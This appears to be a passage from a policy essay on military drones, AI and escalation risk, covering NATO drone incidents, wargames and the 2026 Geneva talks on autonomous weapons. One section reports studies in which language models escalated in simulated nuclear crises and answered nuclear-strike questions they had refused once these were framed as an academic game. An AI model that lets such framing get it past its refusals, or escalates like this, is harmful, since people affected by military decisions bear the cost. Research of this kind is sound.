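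Polish forces fired only at drones that posed a direct threat, according to the Polish government. Prime Minister Donald Tusk then asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member can request when it feels threatened. That is a much milder step than invoking Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. According to Litnarovych (2025) in *Poland Says 19 Russian Drones Violated Airspace as NATO Jets Intercept Threats*, Tusk said he made the request because shooting down the drones had changed the political situation. He told ministers that he had no reason to claim Poland was on the brink of war, although "a line has been crossed" (RFE/RL).

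The drone incursion into Poland is a weak example of commanders having no rules to follow. NATO's military headquarters said it was the first time the alliance's aircraft had engaged potential threats in allied airspace, yet the pilots evidently knew which drones they could shoot at. Tusk said the "procedures worked". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the incident led to no fighting between NATO and Russia.

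The Baltic incidents of 2026 have been harder to handle because the drones may not be Russian. On the night of 10–11 November a drone flew from Belarus into Lithuania, then briefly into Poland and back. Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026) reports that pilots found it near Kaunas, held fire because it was over a built-up area, and later tried and failed twice to destroy it. Pieces of a missile landed in a rural district. A military official thought the drone might have strayed during a large Ukrainian attack on Russia. On 27 November a drone crossed briefly into Latvia, which launched an interceptor drone. Cole's *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (2026) reports that the Latvian military did not identify where the intruding drone had come from.

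A government that treated every drone entering its airspace as a Russian attack could retaliate for a Ukrainian navigation failure. A rule that separates shooting a drone down from blaming somebody for it would lower that risk, and NATO seems to work roughly this way. French jets shot down a drone over Latvia in June 2026 (Sytas and Laizans, 2026, *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace*) and Italian jets shot one down over Lithuania in September (ABC News, 2026, *NATO jets down drone in Lithuanian airspace*), and neither shootdown widened the war.

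The allies have been slower to revise their plans. Altman's *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense* (2026) reported on the new air defence plan a year after the Polish incident. On 1 December 2026, NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte said members still disagreed about whether to shoot down drones and missiles over Ukraine, before they reach allied territory. B.T.'s *Nato-lande er uenige om nedskydning af droner over Ukraine* (2026) adds that three Russian missiles had entered Polish airspace on 20 November.

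The disagreement over whether NATO should fire on drones over Ukraine is more about policy than doctrine. A slow decision may be safer, because firing there would take NATO forces into the airspace of a war they have stayed out of. Delaying the rules for allied airspace has no such benefit. Poland and the Baltic states would still face foreign drones even if they bought fewer of their own.

### Ten minutes from a strike on Iran

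In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a reconnaissance drone worth about $130 million. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. According to the United States Institute of Peace, President Donald Trump ordered strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then called them off when aircraft were already in the air.

Trump's account differed slightly. DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019) reports him saying that he never gave final approval. He said he asked how many people would die, a general told him 150, and he stopped the operation ten minutes before it was due. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2019), he said he did not consider that many deaths "proportionate" to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

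On either account, the US government came close to killing about 150 people before the president weighed those deaths against the loss of a drone. The US military had flown Global Hawks on operations since 2001, so it had had 18 years to work out how to respond to losing one. Officials may have had secret guidance on this, but it evidently did not stop the staff from preparing the strikes.

Internal lag seems to have contributed here, although the missing guidance was partly a matter of policy. Fielding the Global Hawk later would have postponed the problem. Agreeing on a range of responses before flying it near Iran would have dealt with the problem more directly and need not have delayed the aircraft.

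### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Trump also said a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference". Two Turkish shootdowns in 2015 provide a rough test of that. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed across its border, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

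Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested the difference with 28 people who had military experience. Seven teams of three to five each acted as a US planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia used a surface-to-air missile to destroy an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying over an ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three had the same scenario, except that the aircraft was an MC-12, a small propeller plane, and its crew of four had died.

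| | Lost a drone | Lost a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 4 | 3 |
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery mission | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Voiced a wish to punish the attacker | 0 | 2 |

If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent. For such a small experiment, that is strong evidence that the type of aircraft mattered.

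The players' reasons fit the result. A participant on one of the drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill, while an Army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said "the gloves are off". The drone teams still proposed diplomatic protests, a show of force and fighter escorts for later drone flights, though the escorts would expose pilots to the same missiles. One drone team threatened strikes if Katunia attacked again.

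Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers using a similar scenario and five possible responses, from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, the officers chose milder responses after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so deaths are only part of the explanation.

These results suggest that slow uptake can increase escalation risk for reasons unrelated to rules. A force without drones has to send crews to watch a rival, and losing a crew is more likely to cause escalation than losing a drone. The benefit of using drones shrinks if governments fly them more often, or closer to the enemy, because no crew is at risk. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they expect little retaliation.

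Suppose a country sends 100 crewed flights near a rival each year, loses one, and has a 50 percent chance of retaliating with strikes. Now suppose it sends 500 drone flights and loses ten. Drones reduce the expected number of strikes only if fewer than one loss in 20 leads to them:

10 losses × 1/20 = 0.5, the same as 1 loss × 50 percent.

Four drone teams are too few to show that such teams rarely choose strikes. Even if a third of all such teams would choose them, a sample of four would include none that did about 20 percent of the time.

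Lin-Greenberg acknowledges other limits. All the players were American, nobody played Katunia, and elected leaders may weigh public opinion more than officers do. Repeated losses could also provoke a stronger response, and sooner in a country with few drones to lose. A force behind in drone production could therefore find each loss harder to ignore. The experiment also concerns an unarmed drone that was shot down by a missile, so it does not show how a government would react if a stray attack drone hit a block of flats.

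### Machines reacting to machines

Two rival warships might meet at night, each with software that responds automatically to electronic attack. One ship's software detects the other's radar and jams it. The other ship's software treats the jamming as preparation for an attack and launches decoys, which the first ship's missile defences engage. Even with both systems working as designed, this could all happen before either captain had time to make a call.

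*Risky Business*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, summarises Michael Horowitz's view that fighting at machine speed can bring defeat faster, as well as victory. A government that expects to lose within hours has less time to negotiate and more reason to fire first, so speed can make a crisis dangerous before any machine has acted.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) considers the nuclear case. In a strategically stable situation, two countries that both want to avoid war feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Horowitz describes a 1983 incident in which a Soviet warning system mistakenly showed American missiles on the way, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Designers of a modern AI warning system would have to train it mostly on simulated attacks, because there have been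 hardly any real ones. If a government trusted the system enough to remove the watch officers, no one would be there to question a false alarm.

Horowitz expects users to overrate a technology early on and then, as it improves, to go through periods in which they trust it too little. He does not conclude that AI must make war more likely. The risk of automation bias is greatest in the first stage, which supports delaying adoption where a mistake would be very serious. But a force does not learn how far to trust a machine just by waiting. It has to test the machine, preferably in a setting where errors are less dangerous than in a missile warning centre.

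He also proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement that set rules for encounters between American and Soviet ships at sea. Governments would use it to share information about autonomous systems and reduce the chance that an accident led to a clash. One side's doctrine cannot solve this problem alone, since the captain in the example above could know his own ship's settings perfectly and still misread the other ship's.

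### RAND's wargame

RAND published an exploratory wargame on the subject in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its players fought a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies had large numbers of autonomous systems. China left many decisions to machines but still had many people on its ships and submarines. The United States and Japan did roughly the reverse, keeping people in charge and sending machines forward. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, describes the main moves:

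1. The United States launched a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier to cut it off from China's AI command software, with little effect.
2. American and Japanese ships exercised near disputed islands with their missile defences fully automatic. China only watched.
3. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point of it, and the blockade failed.
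4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot down uncrewed ones. They then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew with casualties. China declared victory, and the American players said they would have considered attacking its carriers next.

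According to RAND's summary, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The moves described in the Sasakawa article point more clearly to other causes. The American players misread a decision that software had made, and China found it easy to attack targets with nobody on board. The article describes no step in which machines fired at each other while their commanders tried to catch up. Speed may have mattered within a move, but the sequence of moves is better evidence for the role of misunderstanding.

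The fifth move also complicates Lin-Greenberg's result, because an attack on uncrewed aircraft led to a lethal response. That response came after China had sunk a ship and tried a blockade, so it fits his warning about repeated attacks. Together the two studies suggest that a government can tolerate losing a first machine fairly easily, but that its rival may then keep attacking until someone is killed.

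RAND judged escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines are at the front, and much more likely when those roles are reversed. But in its wargame, the cautious side lost the initiative. One game with one group of players cannot show how often that would happen.

Delay helps most with this mechanism, particularly for software that can start or widen an attack without human approval. It helps less with missile defence, where a crew waiting for permission may lose the ship. Internal lag makes the danger worse if captains do not know which settings to use near a rival. Settled doctrine is not enough on its own, though, because China's software in the wargame might have followed Chinese doctrine exactly and still confused the Americans.

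### Fear of defeat and fear of losing the network

When weakness leads to escalation, external lag is more clearly the cause. A government that expects its tanks and aircraft to lose quickly may threaten to use nuclear weapons much earlier. NATO did this in the 1950s, when its members doubted that their ground forces could stop a Soviet invasion. NATO's problem was mainly that it was outnumbered, but a force pinned down by enemy drones would be in a similar position. Armenia, which had no nuclear weapons, turned to ballistic missiles when it was losing in 2020.

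Weakness may also lead a state to automate dangerously. Horowitz argues that countries are more likely to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces if they doubt those forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to make sure it could retaliate. By most accounts it would detect a nuclear attack, try to reach the General Staff and, if nobody answered, pass the authority to launch to local commanders. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

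According to this argument, slow uptake can lead a country to take more risks later and can tempt a stronger rival to attack it. Neither outcome is certain, since a government that knows it is weak may back down. The chance of war also depends on what the two sides are disputing, which doctrine does not change.

Catching up also brings a danger. In a 2016 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacquelyn Schneider described how digital technology makes a military both more capable and more vulnerable. Some armies use a network to fight better and can carry on if it fails. But an army that cannot fight without its network gives its enemy a tempting target, and may itself attack early, while the network still works. Schneider later argued, in an article on military revolutions, that instability grows when a force depends heavily on a capability and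 its adversaries can exploit that weakness. Central control and reliance on data make both conditions more likely.

Suppose two armies find targets through a single satellite network. One practises every month with maps, runners and field telephones, while the other gave up that training to save time. Both lose speed if the satellites fail, but only the second has a strong reason to strike before that happens. Both armies bought the same equipment, so the difference comes from internal lag in training and doctrine. The Pentagon reviews funding for exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI, which could discourage training like the first army's.

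Experimental evidence supports part of Schneider's argument. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 in which researchers randomly varied the balance of AI capability between the two sides. The balance did not change how players rated the risk of escalation, but players targeted their rivals' battle networks. The first result weakens the claim that falling behind in AI is alarming in itself. The second is consistent with the idea that networks attract early attacks, regardless of which side has the better one.

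Through this mechanism, delay usually makes escalation between rivals more likely, although a force benefits somewhat if it uses the time to keep its older methods in working order. Buying the new network quickly while continuing to train without it would reduce both fears, but the force would have to maintain two sets of skills.

### Language models in simulated crises

A staff officer can now ask a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, what a rival is likely to do next. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes two early experiments with such models, both from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices also depended heavily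 on how the researchers described the situation.

*Artificial Instinct*, also from 2024, had a different result. This experiment from George Mason University's National Security Institute compared an AI version of the US National Security Council with a human one in a crisis over Taiwan. The human council sent ships through a Chinese blockade and told China that it considered China's attack on an American satellite an act of war, and China backed down. The AI council was more cautious, and China invaded. Each council played only one game, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but it is a reminder that a less aggressive adviser is not always safer.

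Payne's own study used newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, to play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from about 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and announced an intention that could be false. The game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that side it was an accident, much as a government might know that its drone had strayed when its neighbour did not.

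No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even under acute pressure, though some reduced the violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and all-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

Deadlines strongly affected how often the models won. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a time limit and 75 percent of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100 percent to 33 percent. Payne's totals imply that GPT-5.2 played four games without a deadline and eight with one, so its exact percentages mean little. The shift should still worry a headquarters, where almost every request comes with a deadline.

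The wording of a prompt can also affect a model's decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether changing only the prompt's language alters nine models' decisions at the same point in the same game, and its title implies that asking in Japanese makes a strike recommendation less likely. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once the researchers presented it as a move in an academic game. A military staff could bypass the same refusal without noticing by calling its planning session an exercise.

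The game's design limits what researchers can learn from it about war. Only one side has nuclear weapons, and using them eliminates the opponent and wins the game, so a model that launches may be following the scoring. League and Dawson (2026), who ran a nuclear crisis between AI players for *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, raise a broader objection that researchers cannot tell whether escalation comes from the model, the scenario or the rules, because studies use too few runs and lack controls.

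Until researchers can tell, staffs have good reason not to treat one answer from a model as a forecast. Doctrine could require them to ask again with the deadline removed and the two sides' names swapped, and to record whether the advice changed. It could also require a person to write the option of backing down, since Payne's models never chose it. These checks would take minutes, and a staff could learn them in an exercise before relying on the software in a crisis. The lag here is internal, and waiting for the procedure does much less harm than it would for missile defence, because a headquarters can still plan without a chatbot's advice.

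## Whether slow uptake feeds arms races

A government that thinks it has fallen behind may buy weapons in a hurry, long before any crisis. Its rival may see the purchases as a threat and buy more as well, even if neither government wanted to compete. Slow uptake could start this cycle, because the trailing force has the most reason to rush. It could also delay the cycle if rivals see a slow force as harmless and take their time.

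### From a perceived lag to a budget

A government has to estimate its external lag from a rival's wars, parades, exercises and publications, which show equipment better than skill. It can easily believe that the rival is further ahead than it is. When it does, legislators provide money, officials skip slow steps, and the rival notices both.

American officials have described the first half of this cycle in public:

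- July 2025: Hegseth's memo on drones pointed to the casualties in Ukraine and to the millions of cheap drones that adversaries make each year.
- January 2026: Hegseth described military AI as a race in the Pentagon's AI strategy.
- June 2026: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, discussed what would happen if Congress did not pass the one-time drone money. Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, quotes him asking how many "exquisite" weapons the Pentagon would give up for cheap autonomous ones.
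- October 2026: Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion, as Oliverio reported.
- November 2026: The Senate Appropriations Committee justified its defence bill by the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and by the military's slowness in learning from recent wars.

The AI strategy's order to remove "blockers" such as testing also encouraged shortcuts. But the Pentagon had already halved its independent testing office for other stated reasons, so fear of a rival is not their only cause. That fear also affects civilian policy. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, quotes Vice President JD Vance warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

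China's side of the cycle is much harder to trace because its government rarely explains publicly why it buys a particular weapon. The Cold War "missile gap" is a more complete example. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, its leaders boasted about their long-range missiles, American politicians warned that the United States had fallen behind, and the United States expanded its own missile programmes.

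In September 1961 a US intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles. The United States had been building up its forces to counter a Soviet lead that did not exist, and this build-up helped to leave the Soviet Union behind. On 21 October Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric made clear in a speech that the United States was stronger. The following summer the Soviet Union began shipping shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to protect Cuba and partly to make up for its weakness in long-range missiles.

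### The case against calling it an arms race

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "arms race" is the wrong name for competition in military AI. AI is a general-purpose technology, he writes, more like electricity than a missile. He also applies political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which an arms race takes place between rivals of roughly comparable strength whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time, because of pressure from each other rather than domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent and sometimes 20 to 25 percent.

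Scharre found that military AI spending was far below this level. The United States spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, or 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. The 2027 figures below, except for the administration's request, come from the bill the Senate Appropriations Committee released in November 2026.

| US spending | Amount | Compared with that year's budget |
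|---|---|---|
| AI research and development, 2020 | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| Drones and counter-drone systems, 2027 (Senate bill) | $6.2 billion | 0.6% |
| Shipbuilding, 2027 (Senate bill) | $42 billion | 4% |
| Munitions, 2027 (Senate bill) | $47.2 billion | 4% |
| Autonomous warfare group, 2027 (request) | $54.6 billion | 5% |

The categories do not match exactly, because many drones contain no AI and the Pentagon spreads spending on AI software across other parts of its budget. Even so, the Senate bill gives nearly eight times as much to munitions as to drones and counter-drone systems. One reason is that the fighting in 2026 showed how small American munitions stocks were.

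Total spending comes closer to Wallace's threshold. Steckler put US defence spending in 2026 at roughly $1 trillion, and the Senate bill provides nearly $1.1 trillion for 2027, an increase of about 10 percent before inflation, or about 15 percent if Congress adds Hegseth's $50 billion. Both totals are rounded and may not cover the same programmes, so the true rate could be above or below the threshold. Wallace's definition requires both rivals to exceed it, and China's announced defence budget grew by 7.2 percent in 2025, the same as in the two previous years. That rate is below the threshold, though outside analysts think China spends more than it announces.

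Scharre's objection therefore still holds for military spending as a whole. It is weaker for drones, given the huge increase the administration requested for the autonomous warfare group. Wallace's measure could also miss a real competition. If the Pentagon paid for drones by giving up aircraft, as Michael suggested, its total spending might not rise.

Other measures can mislead too. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns that there are enough AI statistics to support any story. Its own review found mixed results but pointed to an American lead. Officials seeking funding can still find a measure on which their country trails.

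Scharre prefers to call the competition a "security dilemma", in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. He notes that Germany's interest in poison gas before and during the First World War arose partly from fear of French work on it, and that both armies suffered from a weapon that gave neither much advantage. He worries that automation could follow the same course, with each side letting machines make more decisions to keep up with the other until people can no longer control the pace of a war.

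He also worries that states will cut testing short. The Pentagon felt pressure to do so even without a close rival in the same technology. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, it ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members.

A military that develops weapons slowly can still rush parts of the process. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first concept to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon began production before the first test flight. Scharre concludes that the main danger is skipping tests, not starting early or late. An army could therefore be ten years behind its rivals and still issue an untested drone.

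### A game of testing and rushing

A simple game shows when fear of a rival makes it sensible to skip tests. North and South are each developing an autonomous weapon and must choose whether to test it first or rush it into service, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are North's payoffs, and South's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | South tests first | South rushes |
|---|---|---|
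| North tests first | 3 | 1 |
| North rushes | 4 | 2 |

If South tests, North gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If South rushes, North gets 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. North does better by rushing either way, and so does South. In this prisoner's dilemma, both rush and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had tested.

Now suppose that untested weapons fail so often that rushing against a tester pays only 2.5. If both states test, neither gains by switching. But if both rush, neither gains by switching either, because a state that tests alone gets only 1. North's best choice now depends on *q*, the probability it gives to South testing:

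Testing pays 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*

Rushing pays 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 0.5*q*

Testing pays more when 1.5*q* is greater than 1, which means that *q* must be above two thirds.

| North's estimate that South will test | Payoff from testing | Payoff from rushing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 67% | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.25 |

This result requires a high failure rate. Suppose a side that rushes against a side that tests gets a payoff of 4 if its untested weapon works and 1 if it fails. Its average payoff is 2.5 only if half of untested weapons fail. If fewer than a third fail, the average is above 3, and North should rush whatever it believes about South.

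When failures are common enough for beliefs to matter, a mistaken belief about a rival's lag can start a rush. Suppose North puts the chance of South testing at 80 percent and plans to test. South then parades a new drone years earlier than North expected. South may have started work earlier than North thought, or it may have skipped its tests. If North suspects skipped tests and lowers its estimate to 50 percent, it should rush, even though South may have tested everything. Believing that South is far behind can have the same effect, because North may then expect South to skip tests to catch up.

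Official statements also affect how much each side expects its rivals to rush. According to Scharre, a US commission on AI and national security judged that Russia and China would probably field AI systems after less rigorous testing than American ones. The commission may have been right, but anyone who believes it has less reason to wait for tests. Hegseth's claim that "speed wins" gives Chinese planners similar grounds to expect the United States to rush. Scharre therefore advises governments to avoid talk of an arms race.

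### What the game leaves out

In the game each state chooses once, but real governments choose again every year. If each can see what the other did last time, testing can last even when rushing scores 4. A state that rushes gains one point that year, but if its rival responds by rushing from then on, it loses a point in every later year. Testing is then the better choice for any state that values each year more than half as much as the year before. However, it can be hard to see whether a rival has tested its software.

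Real states also differ from one another. A government that expects to lose a war soon may care little about an accident in five years. A state far ahead of its rivals can take time to test even if they rush. States can also test more or less thoroughly, as the V-22 shows. Other states with their own rivals may join the race.

The payoffs cover only North and South, so they do not count civilians whom a faulty weapon kills in a third country. Failures on both sides might also lower the payoff of 2 for both states rushing. If it fell below 1, each state would do better to test, whatever it expected the other to do.

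The game's most important omission for slow uptake is the option to wait. A state that tests a weapon develops it and learns how it fails, but a state may wait without doing either. Slow uptake helps prevent a race to skip tests only if the government uses the time for testing.

### How rivals respond to a slow force

There is little evidence that slow uptake calms rivals. China's announced defence budget grew at the same rate in 2023, 2024 and 2025, when the US Army had few small attack drones. Total budgets are a crude measure, since China also buys ships and missiles with American ones in mind. Chinese officials may also have attributed the slow arrival of American drones to bureaucracy, not restraint. A rival that does not know the reason for a delay has to expect that it could end suddenly.

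A slow force may instead tempt its rival to build a lead so large that catching up looks hopeless. Such a lead can discourage the slower force from competing in the same weapons, but it may turn to others, as most navies did when they could not match American aircraft carriers. Scharre also cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that making a rival less secure is not always bad, because it can deter an attack. By that argument, a force that stays behind to avoid alarming its rivals may give up some deterrence.

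The best-supported possibility is that slow uptake leads to a surge in buying later. After years in which American troops had few small drones, the Pentagon delivered attack drones to the Army's squads in little more than a year and asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars. The war in Ukraine would probably have increased demand anyway, but a force that already had drones and trained crews would have had less to buy at once.

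A surge can look like an arms race even if the force ends up no larger than steady growth would have made it. Suppose two governments start with the same military budget and double it over 16 years. One raises it by about 4.5 percent every year, which Wallace would consider normal. The other keeps it flat for 13 years and then doubles it in three, which takes growth of about 26 percent a year. A rival watching the second would see faster growth than in most of Wallace's arms races.

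The Senate committee objects to one-time money because it wants regular orders, so that manufacturers will expand. A second reason to object is that rivals would find steady growth easier to interpret than the sharp jump that Hegseth's plan would produce.

### Publishing doctrine and sharing tests

A government can give its rival more reason to believe that it will test its AI systems. Scharre recommends that states be open about how they test AI and keep people in control of it, although he expects them to withhold technical details. Published doctrine can help by stating who must approve an attack and when a crew may use automatic settings. But foreign readers may dismiss it as propaganda. Western readers have similar trouble judging what Chinese military articles mean.

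Scharre therefore expects "costly signals", such as spending on testing, to be more convincing than words. By that standard, restoring the jobs the Pentagon cut from its testing office would reassure China more than another statement of principles.

States could also share test standards, such as a common method for checking whether guidance software confuses an ambulance with an armoured vehicle. This would make testing cheaper and help each state recognise good tests elsewhere. They would have to be more careful about sharing fixes, which would save lives by preventing accidents but could also encourage more states to skip tests. In the game, if untested weapons failed less often, states would gain more by rushing, and rushing could again become the best choice.

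Horowitz's proposed incident agreement would reduce the danger of encounters between autonomous systems more than it would slow their purchase. The American and Soviet navies kept building ships under the Cold War version. Horowitz's version could slow an arms race indirectly if each side could ask at regular meetings about weapons it had seen, and the answers corrected an exaggerated estimate of the other's lead.

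Scharre compares automated warfare with stock markets, where trading programs can set off sudden crashes and regulators require automatic pauses when prices move too quickly. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on any pause themselves.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of their expert group said it had adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. The next step was to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

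In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's text. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) reports that Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027.

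The conference responsible for the decision opened on 16 November. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) identifies the seven countries as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the laws of war already covered such weapons. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

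The final wording followed a night of concessions. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about 2:00 on Saturday 21 November the draft on the screen included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold wants binding rules and calls the result non-committal, but the changes support that description.

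The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument. States left several matters undecided:

- whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework
- whether it will prohibit any weapons or only restate existing law
- what happens if the group cannot agree

The Swiss government, whose ambassador led the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. A diplomat whose country supports new laws told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse. The diplomat's view seems fairest, since the talks will continue but the states most likely to race can still veto any result.

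Russia is right that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, but a rival cannot learn from those laws whether a particular weapon has passed its tests. Even a voluntary agreement could help if states committed to describing their testing and their rules for human control. It would probably leave out software like Maven, because the UN's definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the Pentagon's. Verification would also be difficult because inspectors can count missiles but cannot tell from the outside what software a drone carries.

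Løvold expects governments that are serious about a treaty to pursue one elsewhere. They could do so without the United States or Russia, as the supporters of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines did. Many countries joined and destroyed their stocks. But in 2025 Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Countries that joined an autonomous weapons treaty could come under the same pressure if they bordered a well-armed non-member.
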